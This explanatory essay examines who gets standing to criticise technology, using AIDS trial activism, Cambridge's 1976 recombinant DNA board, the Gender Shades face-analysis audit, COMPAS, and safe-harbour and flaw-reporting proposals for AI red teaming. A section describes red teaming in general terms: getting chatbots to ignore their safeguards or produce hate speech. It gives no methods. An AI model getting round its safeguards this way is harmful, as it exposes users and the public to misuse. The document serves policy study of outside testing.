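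Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to the researchers, but he later came to see Harrington as an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the trials, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. Once they could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by professional norms to consider the activists' arguments on their merits. The activists gained standing by acquiring what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

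The activists also became recognised as representatives of patients. Researchers needed patients who would enrol in trials and follow the rules. The activists presented themselves as those patients' organised voice, and could summon hundreds or thousands of demonstrators to support a request. A researcher who ignored them might not fill a trial. Their influence came from bargaining power as much as credibility, and many other affected groups lack that power. A family scored by a child-welfare algorithm may know which entries in its file are wrong, but the agency can score the family without its cooperation.

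Next, the activists combined moral arguments with methodological ones. Most participants in the early trials were middle-class white men. Activists said that women, minorities, people who inject drugs and people with haemophilia deserved the same access to experimental treatment. They added, with support from some biostatisticians, that results from a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would later take the drug. A researcher unmoved by the appeal to fairness still had to answer the statistical point. The moral argument was fairly new, because research ethics had mostly tried to protect people from the risks of experiments, while the activists treated taking part as a benefit. Epstein notes that African Americans, whom researchers had abused in earlier experiments, might be much less eager to enrol than middle-class white gay men.

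The last tactic was to take sides in an existing dispute among scientists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones. Fastidious trials use similar patients and remove as much ambiguity as possible to get a clear answer. Pragmatic trials accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice because their purpose is to guide it. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, learned of the distinction from a book on research ethics, and activists adopted the pragmatic side. They could then criticise the trials without attacking science, since a Yale professor had made much the same criticism.

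They also had their own evidence. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that he believed might keep him from going blind, but the protocol excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the best trial. According to the activists, other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took additional medicines once they were in. Rules meant to produce clean data were therefore helping to spoil it. Patients knew who was breaking the rules and why, and this comes closest, in Epstein's account, to knowledge that specialists lacked because of their position.

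Researchers widened the trials' entry criteria, recruited more varied patients and allowed them to take other medication during a study. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and joined review boards at hospitals and advisory boards at drug companies. Their campaigning also helped extend the definition of AIDS to related conditions that affect women. But many of the changes in trial design were already normal in cancer research, as biostatisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew. The activists seem to have decided a debate that was already close. Epstein documents who took part and how the trials ran, but this does not show that the new trials found better treatments.

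The AIDS activists had advantages that few affected groups share. Their leaders tended to be white, middle-class, well-educated men. Gay communities already had organisations, money and many members who were doctors or scientists, and people who tested positive for HIV could often expect some years of outwardly normal health in which to campaign. It was also unclear whom the activists represented. Activists, people with AIDS or HIV, and trial participants were overlapping but distinct groups. One former activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." A prominent gay researcher asked what right the activists had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too.

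Learning the science changed how some activists thought. In 1988 activists had written that it was unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos for conditions that had no effective treatment, and some of the most prominent had moved towards fastidious trials, hoping for firm answers. Other activists accused them of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent, and such tensions contributed to splits in several cities. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted anyone in a fundamental sense, and the leaders may have had good reasons to change their minds. Even so, people who study long enough to get a hearing may end up thinking less like those they speak for.

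### Testimonial injustice

Lein told Epstein that when she walked into a meeting with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, people assumed she was a street activist who knew nothing. They took her more seriously once she spoke. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about the kind of person speaking makes a listener believe them less than they deserve.

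Fricker gives an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, Dickie Greenleaf. She knows Dickie well and has found a ring he promised never to take off. Dickie's father badly wants to know what happened to his son, but he dismisses her suspicion as female intuition, which wrongs her and loses him the best evidence he is likely to get.

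Fricker's idea explains how knowledge can go to waste even when the person who has it speaks up, but not every doubt is an injustice. Richman complained about mistakes in Harrington's first lecture, and a medical student who made them would have drawn the same complaint. To show testimonial injustice, a critic has to argue that the listener would have believed the same words from somebody else. That is hard to establish from a single exchange, but easier when the same listeners repeatedly discount the same kind of speaker.

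### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, relied mainly on the other argument when they demanded a say over recombinant DNA experiments, which few of them claimed to understand. The techniques let biologists move genes between species. Biologists had been the first to worry about the risks. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a public letter of 1974 in which leading molecular biologists agreed to postpone further experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, which meant restricted access, sterilising equipment and a special waste system, according to its student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

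The plan nearly went through without the city's involvement. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the regulation of this research around Boston, describes meetings that few people attended and a city manager who saw nothing for the city to do because nobody had raised a health issue. Then, on 8 June, a local weekly ran a cover story about biohazards at Harvard, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

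Vellucci was easy to discredit. He had long feuded with Harvard, had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, and warned at the hearings of a "Frankenstein" crawling out of the laboratory. But he also asked why anyone should do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country when an isolated site might be safer. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had complained for years that others decided where to put hazardous workplaces without considering residents' health. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. That memory was relevant to whether residents should trust an institution's assurances about its waste, though it was not evidence about DNA research.

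The council held its hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records the exchange. The researchers in Cambridge had to use the residents' language because they needed the city's permission, whereas the AIDS activists later had to learn the language of researchers.

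At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which the city later extended by three months. *Asilomar Goes Underground* says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time by a group of politically active scientists, says it covered only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to examine the hazards.

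In a letter, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained the city's choice of board members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The question had reached the council because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks competence should decide who is heard, since the most competent people were the parties to the dispute.

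Sullivan therefore chose residents from different parts of the city. In early August he appointed nine people, none of them a research scientist, according to Science for the People. They included a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and a former mayor. He wanted unbiased people, but at least one member, the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was known to be aligned with Science for the People.

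The board had to find out whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. It was to study the NIH guidelines, containment methods, ways of checking that laboratories complied, and procedures for accidents such as fires. It could hire consultants and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Nobody asked the board whether the research was worth doing, and it described the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond its charge. Some critics cared more about the value of the research than its safety. A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) disputed the promise of a cure for cancer and argued that a cleaner environment and changes in diet and smoking would do more good. Whatever its membership, a panel limited to safety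 could do little with this objection.

The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They ran their meetings like a jury, with arguments from both sides. In December 1976 they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. They had wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", but no one could have met that standard literally, and they accepted a small, uncertain risk with conditions. In their report, they also insisted that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves.

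The council voted 9–0 on 7 February 1977 to turn the conditions into law, and Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added requirements of its own:

- **Containment.** Researchers working at P3 had to use organisms that NIH had certified to at least EK2, a standard of biological containment meant to keep them from surviving outside the laboratory. The city banned anything more hazardous.
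- **Monitoring.** Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether any had survived in laboratory workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
- **Oversight.** Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a community member from outside the institution, whom the city's health board should approve. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
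- **Penalties.** Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the facility.

The scientists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about recombinant DNA, but The Harvard Crimson reported that both praised the work of the citizens on the board, and Wald said they had done very well at educating themselves. Still, the board tightened safety rules that scientists had already written and did not have to invent its own.

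The rules hindered some researchers at first. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. Later the rules helped to attract industry. When the biotechnology company Biogen chose a site for its American laboratory in 1980, it mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but its internal documents show that it also favoured Cambridge because the dispute there was over, while neighbouring towns remained unpredictable. The company helped to revive the ordinance, which the city had repealed by accident in 1978. Next door in Somerville, which had no such law, another firm gave up on its site after facing 200 unconvinced residents.

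Biogen's application also showed how the two arguments can support each other. The city had created the board to give residents a say, and the reconvened board also found a problem that mattered to safety. Many buildings around the site relied on wooden pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers.

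Fifty years later, Cambridge Day (2026) reports no known public health crisis linked to the research in Cambridge or anywhere else. The scientists who expected little danger were apparently right. But nobody could be sure of that in 1976, and being right would not have entitled the scientists to accept the risk on their neighbours' behalf.

### Who gets a say over AI

Much of the argument about AI and affected people follows the Cambridge pattern. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) reviewed the ethics principles, advisory boards and university courses that spread after a run of scandals in the technology industry. Almost everyone in these debates favours ethics, so Green thinks the dispute is over what ethics requires and who has the authority to define it. Under the usual approach, engineers are expected to build better systems but rarely to consider whether to build one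 at all, and people outside the technical professions have no part in defining the problem or the response.

A 2019 analysis that Green cites found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, mostly from the United States and Britain, with none from Africa or South America. They agreed on broad values such as fairness and transparency, but agreeing on what those values require in a particular case is harder. Green argues that this vagueness lets companies practice "ethics-washing", using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to change. He credits the most notable improvements to collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars. The AIDS activists' demonstrations at NIH worked similarly, although the activists then had to follow them with detailed proposals.

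Organisations can also make themselves heard by publishing. In *Expert Reports as Epistemic Participation*, Lenoir and Anderson (2026) examined 19 reports on AI's environmental footprint that nonscientific organisations released between January 2018 and April 2025. They argue that organisations use these reports to share practical methods with, and learn from, others trying to measure the same thing, and to claim influence over which methods and conclusions policymakers accept. Later reports cite earlier ones and build on their forecasts, so work by a publisher with no scientific background can become part of the evidence.

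The quality of that evidence varies. Some consultancies asked companies to estimate how much AI had reduced their own emissions and treated the answers as measurements, often without acknowledging that respondents might exaggerate. Communications staff sometimes help write a report's narrative, and therefore its conclusions. Forecasts are also very uncertain. The electrical equipment company Schneider Electric estimated that AI's energy demand in 2035 would be between 2 and 13 times its 2025 level. Lenoir and Anderson worry that when bodies such as the International Energy Agency welcome everyone into a "global dialogue", they leave readers to work out for themselves which claims are sound.

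The publishers include Microsoft, Google, Deloitte, Goldman Sachs, the OECD and a few think tanks and associations, but no group of people who live beside data centres. Such a group may have published something that Lenoir and Anderson did not count, though its absence is unsurprising, because a persuasive report takes staff, data and a name that journalists recognise. Admitting nonscientists to a technical debate can therefore bring in more companies and banks without bringing in the people who bear the harm. The publishers also faced a weaker check than the AIDS activists did, since Harrington had to present his claims, errors included, to a room of virologists.

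### Who speaks for affected people

Critics often dismiss the representatives of affected people as self-appointed, but how much this matters depends on what the representatives are claiming. Others could check Sutton's account of the entry rules, so it was useful whether or not anyone had chosen him to give it. A person who says that patients accept a certain risk needs some authority from the patients. NIH tried to provide that authority through a formal group of elected activists, which was supposed to represent every community affected by HIV, but gay men continued to dominate it. In Cambridge, an official appointed an advisory board, and elected councillors made the decision. A company whose AI system has users in a hundred countries has no comparable elected body to answer to.

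Affected people also disagree with one another. At a market in Cambridge, residents could visit one booth that supported the research and another that opposed it. A former member of the review board later told a hearing that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened" by Biogen's plans. The council still allowed them by 8 votes to 1. Disagreement is a poor reason to ignore everyone, since standing entitles an objector to an answer, not a veto. But voting can be unfair when the risk is uneven, because the people living closest to a laboratory may bear most of the danger and still be a small minority of the city.

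Future victims cannot speak, so anyone who represents them is self-appointed. The AIDS trials raised a mild version of this problem. Activists argued for the needs of people who were already ill, while researchers defended strict trials because they benefited society, including people who did not yet have the disease. The researchers were in effect speaking for those later patients, and some activists eventually came to agree with them. Generations not yet born cannot correct those who claim to speak for them. People can invoke them to argue either for slowing AI down because it might kill them or for speeding it up because it might cure their diseases.

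Catastrophic risks create a related problem, because they affect everyone. In 1976 Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge, when Harvard had visitors from all over and an escaped organism would concern the whole world. He was trying to deflect the residents' questions, but he was right that the danger extended beyond the city. If an AI system threatened all of humanity, everyone would have a claim to be heard, and being at risk would not help anyone decide whom to hear first.

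Finally, an institution may consult people only for show. Fauci admitted that one reason to bring activists into NIH programmes was to get a feel for "what would play in Peoria", meaning what ordinary Americans would accept. The activists' involvement became more than public relations because they could vote on committees and influence enrolment. In Cambridge, the moratorium stayed in force while the board deliberated, so the universities had a reason to want the board's approval.

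Green finds that the corporate versions have much less power. He writes that ethics boards inside technology companies cannot veto projects, and he doubts that outside groups have much influence in the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. His main evidence is that the human rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020, saying that civil society had a shrinking role there and that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. One departing member's account is weak evidence about the other outside groups, but it does illustrate the difference in power. Access Now could only leave because it had nothing like Cambridge's power to close a laboratory.

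## The view that independence and access matter more than credentials

Supporters of a third view put less weight on who the critic is, because the people who understand an AI system may not be free to criticise it. An engineer employed by the developer may know the system thoroughly but have good reasons not to criticise it in public, while the people it harms may want to object but have no way to see how it works. Supporters of this view hold that a claim deserves trust when it has withstood criticism from people who can see the evidence and do not answer to whoever made it.

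Suppose a company says that its face-analysis software works equally well for everyone. The company's reputation is a poor guide to whether this is true, because it might have the same reputation if it had never tried the software on dark-skinned women. Listeners have much better reason to believe the company if outsiders have looked hard for a difference in performance and found none. If the company has kept outsiders from looking, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence for its claim.

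### Longino's norms for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino developed a version of this argument for science, notably in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Researchers rely on background assumptions that they rarely notice, and colleagues who share them are unlikely to notice them either. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that a mixed community is better at finding and correcting these assumptions. Longino therefore attributes the ability to acquire scientific knowledge to communities, not individual scientists. Criticism helps find and correct assumptions only if the community meets four norms.

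Critics need recognised public venues, such as journals and conferences. If a tester only emails a developer about a flaw in its chatbot, the developer can fix it, but nobody else can check the report or test rival chatbots for the same flaw.

Longino also requires uptake of criticism, which is close to giving critics standing. Members of the community have to respond with new data or arguments, and change their minds when the criticism is good. A developer that thanks a tester for a complaint about its model but changes nothing and gives no reason has not met this norm.

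Critics and defenders also need shared standards, because a criticism is relevant only if it appeals to something both sides accept. A company may say that its software classifies 88% of faces correctly, while a critic replies that it misclassifies a third of dark-skinned women. Both figures can be true of the same software, and the two sides can't settle the dispute until they agree on whether average accuracy is the right test.

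The remaining norm, tempered equality of intellectual authority, is that people should get a hearing because of their arguments and not their rank or connections, though the community may take ability and training into account. That qualification leaves room for the kind of experience Collins and Evans value. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's research-access programmes. If the impression is right, personal connections partly determine who gets the chance to criticise.

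Longino was writing about scientific communities, whose members can usually see one another's methods and data. An AI company can present a paper at a conference, answer every question and still be the only party able to rerun the test, so her norms should also require access to the evidence. Some philosophers have also asked what authority a philosopher has to prescribe ideals for a community. With AI companies the difficulty is practical, because many never agreed to behave like members of a scientific community and someone has to press them to do so.

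### The Gender Shades audit

Researchers pressed several companies over software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs offered to software developers by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru had not yet joined Google.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a better benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one widely used set of faces and 7.4% in another, so a program could fail on most of them and still score well. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and most of their people had skin towards the lightest or darkest end of the range.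 A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers then combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the programs assigned to the wrong sex in April and May 2017.

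| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The African photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis with only the South African photographs, which were consistent in pose and lighting and showed both lighter and darker faces. The error rate for darker-skinned women was still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%. They could not establish the cause. Skin colour may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data, but none of the companies had described that data.

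The researchers did not need the companies' permission, because they used the programs as any outside developer could. This access let them find the difference but not explain it. They were not fully independent, however. A later account of the audit describes the auditors as independent of the companies and their competitors, but the 2018 paper lists Gebru at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's program made the fewest errors on darker-skinned women. A sceptic could suspect bias, but the paper names the parliaments and explains the method, so someone with no connection to Microsoft could build a similar test.

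### The follow-up and Amazon's reply

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the results without company names on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported them with the names. IBM released a new version of its program after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found, in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), that the error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They say nobody had released the benchmark or given it to a company in the meantime, although the 2018 paper had invited readers to download it. If they are right, the companies could not simply have fitted their programs to the benchmark.

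IBM had also tested its new version itself, on a similar mix of photographs. It put the error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5%, according to Quartz. In August, Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 16.7 points higher than for its best group, so it was at least 16.7%. Different photographs or settings may account for some of the discrepancy, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure could have been badly misled.

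Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, higher than the retest found at any of the three companies named in 2018. This gap and the speed of the new releases both fit their view that public naming pushes companies to act. But nobody had run the same test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much either had improved without being named. Kairos is also an awkward comparison because Raji and Buolamwini chose it partly for its public engagement with the first audit.

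Amazon, which makes the face software Rekognition, responded the day after publication. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, called the paper and the press coverage "misleading". His main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as a person's sex, when the public worry was about facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticised journalists for confusing the two.

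The distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition is sound, because an error rate for guessing sex does not measure how often the police will match the wrong face. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias. She also argued that even accurate software can be used for mass surveillance, a separate objection that Amazon could not have answered with any accuracy figure. Raji and Buolamwini later cited a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as evidence that the concern about bias extends to facial recognition.

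Wood also complained that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores the program's answers. Amazon advised police forces to use 99% for facial recognition. But the Washington County Sheriff's Office told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold, so Amazon's advice was weak evidence of how the police used the software.

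Finally, Wood reported that Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy. The test used a version Amazon had improved in November, after the August audit. A company that updates its product every few months can call almost any outside test out of date. Wood may have been right about the November version, but he gave no error rates. Amazon also sorted people by ethnicity, which Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided because skin colour varies so much within an ethnic group.

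Wood said that Amazon could not reproduce the results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate. The researchers had kept the benchmark private, which made it harder for companies to tune their software to the test but also harder for Amazon to check the findings. Outsiders had a similar problem with Rekognition because they could not download it and examine it separately from Amazon's service.

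After Amazon gave the researchers a hostile answer, about 45 other AI researchers signed an open letter urging the company to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Computerworld identified the signatories by their employers, which were Amazon's competitors, in its headline *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. Credentials therefore helped to attract attention even in a dispute about measurements.

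### What stops outside testing

The face audits involved ordinary use of the software, but a safety test of a chatbot or image generator often means getting it to do something the company's terms of service forbid, such as produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards. Researchers call these deliberate attacks red teaming. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven developers' policies in early 2024 and found that these terms deterred honest researchers along with malicious users. A company could close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason, and they found evidence of an appeals process at only three developers.

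"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars. Its terms warned that if a user's infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

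In the United States, a company might also sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law for bypassing technical protections. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

Even researchers who face no threats from companies may have too little access to their models. With a closed model, most can study only the final answers, and they often cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The company may also change or withdraw the model before they finish.

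It is unclear how much research these obstacles have prevented. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they acknowledge left out anyone who had given up on such research. They also withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check those cases.

### Safe harbours and shared reports

The same paper proposes two voluntary commitments, each called a safe harbour. In the legal one, a company promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic were at the time. It can give up only its own civil claims, so a researcher could still face prosecution.

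Under the technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise researchers' accounts. It lets an independent body review requests for access, or at least offers a transparent appeal and restores wrongly suspended accounts. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, respect privacy, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a plan by 34 authors for handling flaws once somebody finds them. A method that defeats one company's model often works on others, but a researcher may tell only one company, or none. Under the plan, researchers would fill in a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected company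 and, after a delay, to the public.

Companies have adopted parts of both plans. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though its authors found the safe harbour's scope unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty programme for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI 2026). Longpre and Appel had recommended a broader scope of this kind.

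HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Adopters agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers sued by third parties. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement does not mention account suspensions. It names Anthropic as a customer but does not say whether Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that adoption is voluntary.

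*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working demonstration of shared reporting, an online form that produces one report and can send it to many developers, security agencies and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connect their systems to it. The team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or gets flaws fixed sooner.

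Its survey of 12 existing reporting systems found that only three accepted anonymous reports and that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

Existing law and policy address only part of the problem. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not those who study AI safety. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of incidents involving high-risk systems, but this requirement does not protect an outsider who finds a flaw before it has hurt anyone, or give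 researchers a legal right to data.

### Access on the developer's terms

A developer that grants access can also take it away, which gives testers a reason to soften their criticism. Longpre and Appel rank evaluations by their independence, from those done by a company's own staff, through contractors, to researchers who have no contract with the company. More independent evaluators tend to have less access. A contractor may get to study a model before release but will probably want another contract. Outside researchers can publish freely, though they may see only what every customer sees. An evaluator such as METR, which reviews developers' safety claims, cannot avoid this tradeoff when the evidence it needs is confidential.

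The 2024 proposal's main remedy is to let universities or non-profits decide who gets access. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social-media data. The proposal acknowledges that this would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or left out their more critical ones. It could also make access depend on credentials again. Southen, an artist with no university to vouch for him, might have struggled to get approval in advance. The alternative remedy, a fair appeal after a suspension, would have suited him better because it depends on a researcher's conduct rather than their employer.

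Developers have also helped design the reporting schemes, and employees of Google and Microsoft co-wrote the 2025 plan. A useful reporting system would be hard to build without the companies that have to act on the reports, and FLARE-AI limits their control by letting the reporter choose who receives each report. A tester's dependence on a developer does the most damage when the company can block publication or withdraw access without giving a reason.

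### Help for attackers

Companies forbid attacks on their models because some attackers mean harm, and a safe harbour might give them an excuse. The 2024 proposal answers this concern by making protection depend on conduct. A person who steals data or publishes a dangerous method without warning breaks the rules and can still be sued.

This reply is more convincing about lawsuits than about account suspensions. A court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a company that sees a user asking for help with a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut that user off. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" acknowledges that telling researchers from attackers is the main challenge for a technical safe harbour. Reviewing researchers in advance would help, but it would also bring the delays and favouritism that the proposal is meant to reduce.

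Publishing a flaw can help attackers, though how much depends on the flaw. The usual 90 days of confidentiality would have run out long before Microsoft and Megvii released their new face programs in 2018. That would have done little harm, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a program misclassifies darker-skinned women. A method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards is more useful, and if it works on several companies' models, publishing it once the first company has fixed the flaw exposes the others.

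Coordinated reporting should reduce this danger by warning all the companies together, but a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore does not store reports centrally, though each additional recipient is another place where a report could leak. Some material is unsafe or illegal to report even privately, so the form turns away reports that involve child sexual abuse images, which may be a crime to possess, and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Some flaws also remain unsafe to publish after a delay, because nobody can recall published instructions for making a pathogen, even if the company has repaired the model.

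## Can measurement settle a harm claim? COMPAS and the Allegheny screening tool

The Gender Shades audit counted errors that nobody defended. Measurement settles less when both sides accept the numbers but disagree about which ones measure harm. This happened with COMPAS, software that American judges and probation officers use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A different form of the dispute arose over the Allegheny screening tool, which helps officials in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child neglect.

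### The figures from Broward County

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, combines a defendant's answers to a questionnaire with official records to produce a risk score from 1 to 10, labelled low, medium or high. In May 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the software was "biased against blacks". Its article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), showed a photograph of Bernard Parker, whom COMPAS had rated high risk, beside one of Dylan Fugett, whom it had rated low. Two cases are weak evidence, so the same four journalists also published their data and a long account of their method.

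*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) begins by citing a 2013 review of 19 risk tools. The review found that in most cases only one or two American studies had examined a tool's validity, and that the tool's developers had often done the study. The journalists chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is subject to a strong open-records law. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial.

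They then searched court and jail records for each person by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases at random, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Three measures mattered in what followed, and each is a share of a different group. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had flagged as medium or high risk. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated low risk. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend.

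Larson and colleagues found a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, so among people with no recorded new offense, Black defendants were about twice as likely to have been labeled higher risk. The false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The journalists also reported that the predictive value was roughly the same for both groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, but they did not treat this as evidence of fairness.

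### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, published a 37-page technical report. The company's summary, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe mainly argued that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore base rates, meaning how often each group reoffends. Police rearrested Black defendants in the sample more often than white defendants. A tool that is equally accurate for both groups will flag a larger share of the group with the higher rate, and some of those extra flags will be wrong. By the measures Northpointe preferred, the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

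The company also called predictive modelling "a specialized field within statistics" that requires a solid understanding of its techniques. This is boundary-work, since it places journalists outside the group entitled to judge. But Northpointe backed it with an analysis of ProPublica's data that other people could check, so it did answer the journalists.

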